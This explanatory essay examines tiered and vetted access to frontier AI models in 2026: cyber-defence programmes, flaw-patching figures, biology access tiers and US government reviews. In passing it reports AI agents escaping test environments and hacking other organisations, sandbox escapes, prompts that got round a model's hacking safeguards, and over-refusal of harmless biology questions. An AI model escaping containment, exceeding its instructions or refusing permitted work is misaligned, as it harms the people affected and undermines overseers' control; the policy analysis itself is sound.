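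Access tiers would work better if models could move to less restricted tiers over time. Open developers are only months behind, so a model that needs tight control at release may soon be no more dangerous than several that anyone can download. Whoever runs the tiers would have to measure the specific capability that caused concern, because an open model can match a closed one in general ability and still be well behind it at hacking or biology.

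## How did access come to depend on who the user is?

A developer can sort users, as well as models, into tiers. Shevlane's chapter mentioned tiered access for different kinds of user, but only as one of several features of a hosted model. By the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had a programme that gave vetted security workers access to model abilities the companies withheld from the public, and these programmes had become a leading form of structured access.

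### A head start for defenders

Differential access means shaping who can use an AI model's hacking-related abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. A 2025 report for AI developers set out the strategy in detail. The report criticizes developers for usually basing access decisions on how much harm a capability could do and seldom asking whether defenders could use it safely. Even when a developer restricts a capability, attackers may get something similar by downloading an open-weight model, stealing a closed one or building their own. Defenders who obey the rules then face stronger attacks without stronger tools, which the report calls an "offensive overhang".

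The report describes three approaches, which shade into one another.

| Approach | Suits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities | Everyone, with early access, money or technical help for particular defenders | Attackers benefit too, and nobody oversees use |
| Manage access | Medium-risk capabilities | Vetted users, in tiers | Vetting is slow and costly, and may favour rich organisations |
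| Deny by default | The highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would let a petty criminal attack like a state | A few closely checked defenders | Most organisations go without |

To choose among them, a developer first measures the model's skills on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The highest score in any area counts, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another is treated as a 5. According to the report, skill is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on how easily attackers and defenders can use that skill.

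The developer then assesses each defender's maturity, meaning whether the organisation can use the model well and keep it secure, and its criticality, meaning how much damage a successful attack on the organisation would cause. A company that makes an operating system rates highly on both and might get the model with almost no safeguards. A water utility is critical but may have hardly any security staff, so it might benefit more if its software supplier had the model.

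One of the report's four example schemes would authorise a large number of independent security researchers to work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The AI developer would check the researchers, let them use the model to write exploits (working attack code, which also proves that a flaw is real), and monitor their work. The report's sample tiers place such researchers between major software companies, which would have fewer limits, and the public, who would still be subject to the ordinary safeguards. The researchers could get an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target.

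This scheme would reach skilled people whom a programme for large companies would miss. But it is harder to run safely, because the developer has to vet many more people and their computers are probably less secure than a large company's. Another scheme avoids these problems by bringing together a small, trusted group of the most important defenders.

The two best-known programmes of 2026 look much like these two schemes, although the companies' announcements that spring do not mention the report. The report explains its three approaches without using Shevlane's term, but one of its suggestions for the riskiest models is a form of structured access, in which selected defenders reach a service through a secure API.

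### OpenAI starts with the person

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. On 14 April it said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams that protect critical software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities.

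Admission works in stages, as set out in Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026):

1. An individual verifies their identity on a web page, or a company asks its OpenAI representative to admit a team.
2. Those who pass can use existing models with fewer refusals, for security education, defensive programming and responsible research into software flaws.
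3. Members who want more can provide further evidence that they work as defenders and apply for a higher tier.
4. The highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less and can analyse a finished program for flaws or malicious behaviour without its source code.

OpenAI began the last stage with a small group of security companies, organisations and researchers. It doesn't think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", so it wants to rely on objective criteria and automate more of the checks over time. In late April it opened the programme to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices, according to Gold (2026) in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*.

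An identity check confirms who someone is but not what they intend, so a criminal with a genuine passport can pass this first stage. The check mainly makes misuse riskier for the user, because OpenAI knows whom to ban or report. But OpenAI can only act on misuse it notices, which is why it is reluctant to offer the more permissive models to customers whose use it can't see.

The top tier has unlocked different things with each new model. The next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, came out in May with stricter verification. OpenAI said it had trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* (2026).

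By June, OpenAI was using Trusted Access for Cyber to admit users to a wider security programme called Daybreak. In August it divided Daybreak into two levels, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported. Daybreak Blue offers general models, with adjusted safeguards, for work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red adds the specialised Cyber models for writing exploits and testing a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. At both levels OpenAI checks identity and account security, limits use to approved purposes and monitors it, and requires legal declarations, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*.

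OpenAI also tested how often its models completed advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login check.

| Model and level of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, offered through Daybreak Red | 95% |

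Blue adds almost no access for this kind of work. The test is weak evidence about the tasks Blue is meant for, but defenders often need to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will hurry to fix it. Some security researchers have complained that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

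GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. OpenAI says it beats the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, so the top tier now offers a model that is better at security work as well as fewer restrictions. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of Red customers could use it at first, with the rest to get access over the coming weeks.

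The new safeguards include tighter account security and more frequent check-ins between the model and OpenAI during high-risk work. OpenAI also watches for the model itself exceeding its instructions, which vetting users does not prevent. It added this precaution after a summer in which its agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations.

Daybreak's reach is hard to measure. OpenAI spoke of "thousands" of participants in November, much as it had in April. According to its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, which should help those who would pass the checks but couldn't pay for the model. Large institutions are using Daybreak. NATO has processed up to 300 billion tokens in a month through its communications agency, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

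### Anthropic starts with the software

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, a week before OpenAI's expansion. Anthropic based access on how important an organisation's software was, while OpenAI based it on whether the user was a genuine defender. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations also received access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the public could not buy. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, which was priced at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

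In June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many worked in fields with few members in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and in most cases might affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

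Partners search their own code for flaws, write fixes and simulate attacks. At first, confidentiality terms restricted what they could say about their findings. Anthropic relaxed these terms in May so that partners could warn other companies, governments and the public, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Sharing matters because the programme has so few members, and a flaw that one partner finds in shared software may also threaten thousands of organisations outside it.

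| | Trusted Access for Cyber, April 2026 | Project Glasswing, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | People who verify their identity, and teams OpenAI approves | Organisations Anthropic selects for the importance of their software, if they meet its security requirements |
| Number of users | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | About 200 organisations |
| What it unlocks | Fewer refusals from ordinary models and, in the highest tiers, GPT-5.4-Cyber | Claude Mythos Preview |
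| What the company monitors | Use of the models, with possible limits where it can't see that use | The expansion announcement doesn't say; for the later Mythos 5, Anthropic normally keeps customers' data for 30 days |
| Who is left out | People who cannot prove their identity and, from the top tiers, those who cannot show that they work as defenders | Nearly all small organisations and independent researchers |

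Glasswing came close to denying access by default. Anthropic restricted access because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to let the public use such a model. The company also expected many competitors to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best available tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 partners, at most one in a thousand of that number. Despite the careful selection of partners, a few outsiders were using Mythos Preview from the first day.

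Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which is more like OpenAI's. Security professionals who qualify can use Anthropic's public models without some of the safeguards against hacking. In June Anthropic planned to extend the program to models as capable as Mythos, for specific defensive tasks.

The two companies have since moved towards each other. Mboizi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* that by August Anthropic had opened Mythos 5 to corporate security teams, with safeguards and mandatory human review. In November it released Mythos 5.2, which was better still at finding flaws, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. OpenAI had contrasted its openness with Anthropic's caution in April, but it launched its strongest security model to only a handful of customers. Google has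 joined them with its Fairwind Program, which lets vetted defenders use Gemini 4 Argon without its limits on hacking.

None of this shows that Shevlane's work influenced the companies. OpenAI's announcement of 14 April and Anthropic's of 2 June do not use the term "structured access", though companies seldom credit academic work in product announcements, so the omission isn't strong evidence against influence. But OpenAI had been vetting the users of GPT-3 before Shevlane named the practice, and Anthropic had a pressing reason of its own to restrict Mythos Preview. Both companies could easily have developed these programmes without him.

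### How many of the flaws have been fixed?

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone repairs it and they install the repair. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the company's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity.

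The update gives no total for how many of the partners' flaws had been fixed, but it reports that Mozilla fixed 271 in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic withheld most other details because the industry's convention is to wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures they could not check.

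There is much better information about a separate effort, in which Anthropic itself scans open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happens to each finding. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
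| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and less than 2% of everything Claude had flagged. The second figure is low partly because nobody had reviewed most of the 37,966 candidates Claude flagged. Many reports were also recent, so maintainers had had little time to act on them.

Patching is still slow. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that 421 patches had been made by early September. The count then rose by 208 in about two months, or roughly 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the other 4,458 reported flaws, if all of them need patching.

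Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside review. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, examined the ledger in which Anthropic records individual findings. By November it had 7,349 entries, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Garrity counted only 217 entries marked as fixed, about a third of the number on Anthropic's dashboard. In September, the ledger had listed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, but that does not explain why Anthropic's own records differ.

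The dashboard's figure of 94.2% for the share of reviewed findings that were real also needs care. It includes flaws already reported by someone else and flaws that a maintainer will probably never fix, for example because no attacker could reach the code. Claude's severity ratings are doubtful too. Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

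Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November he had analysed 34 of them. Nineteen were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six as low in severity. Stenberg had to read every report, though curl is a single, unusually well-tested project and can't represent the rest.

Anthropic largely agrees with its critics that the bottleneck is now verifying, reporting and patching flaws, and has said so since May. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In response, Anthropic has paid outside firms to check findings, supported a foundation that helps maintainers, and built a scanner that maintainers can use to search their own code. Seven months into Glasswing, Garrity concluded that the work of sorting real flaws from false ones was shifting onto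 the open-source maintainers the project had promised to help.

Who owns the code seems to matter a great deal to whether flaws get fixed. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product built on Anthropic's public models, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference from open-source projects largely to these companies repairing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. This supports the decision to give Glasswing's places to organisations that maintain important code. It also suggests that many defenders could make their software much safer with a public model and enough staff, without waiting for admission to a restricted programme.

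OpenAI has emphasized repairs more in reporting its own results. It says researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, serious flaws in Firefox and wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them new. The Vanguard USA cites a CyberScoop report that the owners had been told of all these flaws and that all were patched. It also cites TechCrunch, which put the cost of the whole search at $1.2 million but reported only that OpenAI had prepared patches for the Linux flaws. This difference matters because a patch doesn't protect users until the maintainers accept it.

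Both companies think the time for repairs is short. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls it a "defender's window", a limited period before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. Anthropic's shortest estimate of how long competitors would take to catch up ended at the start of December 2026. By then differential access had clearly given selected defenders a head start in finding flaws. Judging by the patch counts, they seem to have used only a small part of that head start to repair open-source software.

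### Why is biology behind?

Biologists face the same dual-use problem as security researchers, but developers have less guidance on setting up access tiers for them. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues reviewed the field in July for *BioTIER* (2026) and found little guidance on controlled access for verified researchers. Most policies assumed that a model was either public or private.

Their alternative sorts biological knowledge into three sets:

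- The most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens or get round the screening of DNA orders. Developers should leave these out of training data and refuse questions about them. Biosecurity specialists who test safeguards could have access after additional vetting.
- Dual-use biomedical research, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Verified researchers could ask about this, but the public could not.
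- Related biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects. Every model should answer these for everyone.

The proposal combines filtering with structured access. It would remove a narrow set of topics altogether and use identity checks only for knowledge that legitimate scientists need.

To see how models behave without such tiers, 15 specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions, 398 that a model should refuse to answer for an ordinary user and 144 that it should answer. Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models each question ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious, refusing 96.4% of the risky questions but answering only 76.3% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the risky questions. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Excessive refusal therefore occurred largely in Anthropic's best-protected models, mainly on questions close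 to dangerous subjects.

A tier for verified researchers would make the biggest difference to users of models like Claude. A virologist could get answers that the developer has good reason to withhold from a stranger. But one company can do little alone, since DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of the 398 risky questions in the test. Marshall and colleagues measured whether a model gave the requested information, not whether it was correct, so those answers may be less useful to an attacker than the figure suggests.

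Hosted models can also change their behaviour within weeks. Marshall and colleagues retested four of them at the start of July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on risky questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. A model that answered a researcher's question in May might therefore refuse it in July. Verified status could protect researchers from such swings if the developer set separate, stable rules for verified users.

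These questions test language models. Specialised biological models help scientists design proteins and organisms. They probably need a different kind of control, because a dangerous design request may not look like a dangerous question. The verified downloads and sandboxes that Özcan and colleagues proposed would suit some of these models.

Checking credentials may be easier in biology than in hacking, since many biologists work for institutions that can vouch for them, though independent scientists and those at little-known laboratories could be denied access. The bigger difference is that early access may help less in biology. Programmers can often patch a flaw quickly, but a virologist who learns how a virus might escape existing vaccines still has to develop a new vaccine, test it and get it to people.

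## Who should decide who gets access?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each decide whom to admit to their own vetting programmes. In 2022, Shevlane anticipated the criticism that structured access centralises power in the hands of developers. Developers may make bad decisions about who gets which capabilities, especially if they earn money by selling access, and it is unclear who could hold them to account.

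He replied that publishing a model doesn't give the public control over it either, that wide availability may mostly help people who are already powerful, and that governments or independent bodies can take over decisions about access. In June 2026 the US government took over some of those decisions, first for two Anthropic models and then for one of OpenAI's.

### Does publishing a model share out power?

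Shevlane borrows a distinction between freedoms and powers from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. People have a *freedom* to do something if they have no duty to refrain from it, and a *power* if they can change what others are free or obliged to do. A driver is free to use a public road, for example, but only the authority that sets the speed limit has power over how everyone else uses it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over what the next person does with it.

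"Democratising" AI can mean letting many people use a model, or letting them jointly influence how developers design and deploy it. Shevlane thinks the second is closer to what democracy means in politics. Publishing a model's weights gives more people use of it but makes joint influence harder, because no one can then reliably carry out a collective decision about the model.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't by itself favour structured access. Customers of a hosted model have no power over its rules either, and they have less freedom than someone who holds the weights. Hohfeld also described an *immunity*, which Shevlane leaves out. People have an immunity when nobody else can change their legal position. Open weights provide something like this in practice, since neither the developer nor a government can easily reach a copy on someone's own machine. Customers of a hosted model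 can lose access because of a single letter, as Anthropic's did in June.

Shevlane uses handcuffs to illustrate who benefits when a technology spreads. Making handcuffs widely available helps the police, who have the legal authority to make arrests, but doesn't give that authority to anyone else. Many AI tools similarly depend on legal authority, money or data. An employer can use AI to monitor staff, for example, but an employee can't use the same system to monitor the employer. Shevlane calls the analogy crude and concludes only that spreading a technology does not reliably equalise power.

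The analogy fits surveillance much better than software security. A volunteer who maintains a free program needs no special authority to search it for flaws, and may gain more from a capable model than a company that already employs a security team. For this kind of work, restricting access can favour the powerful, because large organisations can get approved more easily.

Shevlane also hoped that structured access could prevent abuses of power, for instance if developers refused to serve governments that want AI for political repression. But a developer that refuses a government may face serious consequences. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic's lawsuit was still in the courts in late June, according to the Los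 Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

### Handing the decision to a regulator

The remaining reply is that a developer could act like a shop that sells alcohol. The state decides who is too young to buy it, and the shop turns those people away. Governments could likewise decide which AI capabilities developers may offer, in what form and to whom. They could also guarantee outside researchers some minimum access, as the EU has begun to do for evaluators. Shevlane adds that independent civil-society bodies could set these standards instead.

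This deals with the objection more directly than the arguments about power do, because it takes the decision away from a company with something to sell. It also depends heavily on how good the rules are. An age limit for alcohol is public and applies to every shop, the shopkeeper can check a customer's age on an ID card, and a shop can dispute a fine in court. The American interventions of 2026 had few of these features.

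### What did the order of 2 June set up?

The administration spent months arguing over how far to go. An early draft of its executive order would have made government review of new models compulsory, and a later one gave officials 90 days for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 made review voluntary and cut the period to 30 days. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a process along these lines:

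1. Agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

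The government's own access would be a form of structured access, since the order calls for confidentiality, limits on use and protection of the developer's intellectual property. The order does not use the term.

In the text of the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although press reports described them as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long a model may then stay with those partners. It also contains no criteria for choosing them, as *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, pointed out. The stated purpose is to encourage secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A separate section directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. This goes some way towards helping smaller organisations,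 but it gives them no right to access, and by its own terms the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

Much of the reaction concerned how voluntary the arrangement would be. The Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, welcomed it as a "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the order was voluntary in form but set up a substantial system for reviewing models before release. Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in that position, as Tom's Hardware reported.

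The Congressional Research Service wrote in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was narrow, or the review was too short. It added that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could give hackers a new target.

The order also leaves the government with more than one interest in who gets access. Three days after signing it, Trump issued the national-security memorandum that sought to stop vendors from switching off systems agencies rely on. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum also directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The NSA, which would decide which models need special treatment, both gathers foreign intelligence and defends American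 systems. It may be good at judging how dangerous a hacking tool is, but it also has reasons to want the tool for itself.

### Why did Anthropic take two models offline?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing.

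On the evening of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including its own employees, from using either model. An American official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

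The directive relied on export-control powers that the order of 2 June had left in place, not on the voluntary framework, which agencies had yet to design. The order says only that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from requiring a licence under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the department was requiring one for Fable and Mythos.

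Officials feared that users could get round Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic, had found prompts that led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly on such a report. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable is the same model, and its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. When officials first hear of a way round the safeguards, they can't be sure how much it unlocks, and attackers could use it while officials find out.

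But the evidence for this particular suspension looks weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models had found the same flaws, and that at least eight other models, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, also reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those already posed by other public models, including models made in China. According to the Los Angeles Times, he told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the suspension had a factual basis.

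This is the marginal-risk argument from the debate over open-weight models, applied to a hosted one. The suspension also stopped everything else that Fable's users did with the model.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. But it complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It also argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, so withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied the same standard to every developer.

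It is hard to tell how much the quarrel between Anthropic and the administration mattered. David Sacks, who helps lead Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive for alarming Washington in April by presenting Mythos as a cyber weapon, though he conceded that the warning was partly true. The administration restricted an OpenAI model two weeks later, which suggests that officials were worried about hacking abilities in general, not only about one company.

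### How did Anthropic get the models back?

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Around 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure reportedly regained access (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Four days later, Lutnick wrote that exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed a licence, ending an 18-day standoff, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

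In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that government testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If the testers did think that of the old safeguards, their assessment supports Anthropic's view that the suspension was unnecessary.

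Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, contribute computing power, and share its reports on misuse before publishing them. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. But Anthropic negotiated while its two newest models were offline, so it is unclear how freely it made the new promises. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick publicly said the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a much broader aim than fixing a faulty safeguard.

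A more lasting result may be a common way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under its proposal, a bypass would score highly if it

- gives attackers much more than existing tools do;
- works for many kinds of attack;
- takes little effort to turn into an attack; and
- is easy to find.

According to Anthropic, the technique in Amazon's report would have scored very low on the first test. Agreed scores would give officials a firmer basis for action than a single demonstration. The scores would be more credible if a body other than the companies had the final say over the scale, because a lenient scale would spare the companies from having to withdraw their products.

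### OpenAI's twenty customers

OpenAI released a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. This time the government had made a request before the launch, so no existing customers lost a model. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies could use the preview and that the government had approved them. In its own announcement, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Telling officials who the customers are concedes much less than letting officials reject them. OpenAI did not name the companies at the time, so outsiders could not judge whether they were the ones that most needed the model.

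OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It objected that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, security workers and partners abroad, but accepted the process as the surest route to a wide release within weeks.

OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution. Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, roughly matched Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. It found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox but did not build a complete working attack on its own, and OpenAI judged it to be below the company's highest risk threshold for hacking. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It therefore objected to a process in which the government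 influences who gets access, but did not object to releasing the model in stages.

By 8 July the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for general release. CAISI had done more testing, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, who stayed to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The restriction lasted less than two weeks, so this review did not cause the long delay that opponents of regulation fear. But Axios described the government and the companies as negotiating access case by case. A large developer can send its experts and chief executive to such talks, which would be much harder for a university group or a small company. Without settled rules, these smaller groups also could not predict the outcome.

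### What became of the framework?

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. An official said in August that it was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House had not published it as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*).

By then, companies were eager to become trusted partners and get new models before the public did. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America, and reported confusion about the programme outside the administration. The framework was unpublished, so companies that wanted to join had no official public text explaining how the government would choose.

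Some secrecy is justified, because publishing detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers, and a list of partners would show them which organisations to break into to reach an unreleased model. Neither reason applies to the rules for admission or to how a rejected company can appeal. Publishing those would make it easier to check whether the administration was using the list to punish its opponents, as Londoño feared.

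In October the Federation of American Scientists, which advises on science policy, published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which considers how to strengthen the order. It argues that people should have evidence they can verify for AI's high-stakes outputs, rather than having to trust institutions alone. The same standard could apply to the government's decisions about access.

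### Users outside the United States

The June directive judged risk by nationality, which is a very rough measure. Most foreigners who used Fable posed no threat, and an American criminal could have kept using it if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by passport. To sort them, the company would have needed proof of nationality from everyone, including Americans. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, that would have meant collecting an enormous number of identity records, which would threaten privacy and attract hackers.

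Fable came back for everyone at once, but Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations at first. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing its international Glasswing partners with the government. People in different countries use the same software, so a flaw that a foreign partner fails to find can also harm Americans.

Even a fair and open American process would leave foreign users in a weak position, because they cannot vote for the government that can take away their access to a model. An open-weight model protects them from losing access this way, which supports Gomes's case for open models in countries that cannot train advanced models themselves. Countries that depend on hosted American models now have to consider American politics as well as the developer's rules.

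### Three other ways to decide

There are at least three alternatives to letting developers and officials negotiate over each model. OpenAI wants to rely more on objective criteria that software can apply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that regulators sort AI systems into tiers. Shevlane suggested a body that would host models for many developers.

| | Automatic criteria | Tiers run by regulators | Neutral hosting body |
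|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The developer | National AI safety institutes and an international standards body | Experts employed by the host |
| What they judge | The user and the intended work | The AI system, which then determines who may use it | Each model and who should reach which capabilities |
| Who holds the model | The developer | The developer, for the most capable systems | The host |
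| What it needs first | Reliable evidence about users | Legal authority and agreement between countries | Developers willing to hand over their models |

OpenAI said in its GPT-5.6 announcement it was working with business customers on access that varies with the risk of a customer, a user or a task. Some of the tools for this already exist. Software can pause a risky answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and flagged activity can lead to a review of the whole account.

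Automatic criteria could be applied consistently to far more applicants than a committee could handle, with less room for favouritism. But OpenAI would still write the criteria, so the objection that developers have too much power would remain. Seemingly neutral criteria, such as having a known employer, can also exclude people who work alone. Rejected applicants would need a reason and a person to appeal to. Outsiders could test the criteria for such errors if OpenAI let them, though publishing every detail would help impostors pass.

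Toh and Jain, who cite Shevlane, would not let the developer decide who gets access. Their first tier, for learning, covers systems with limited abilities, which anyone may download or use anonymously. The second, for research and development, requires more identification and monitoring as capability rises. The third covers the most advanced systems. Only vetted organisations get structured access to these, and nobody publishes the weights.

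A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (*S*). The highest rating decides the tier:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>).

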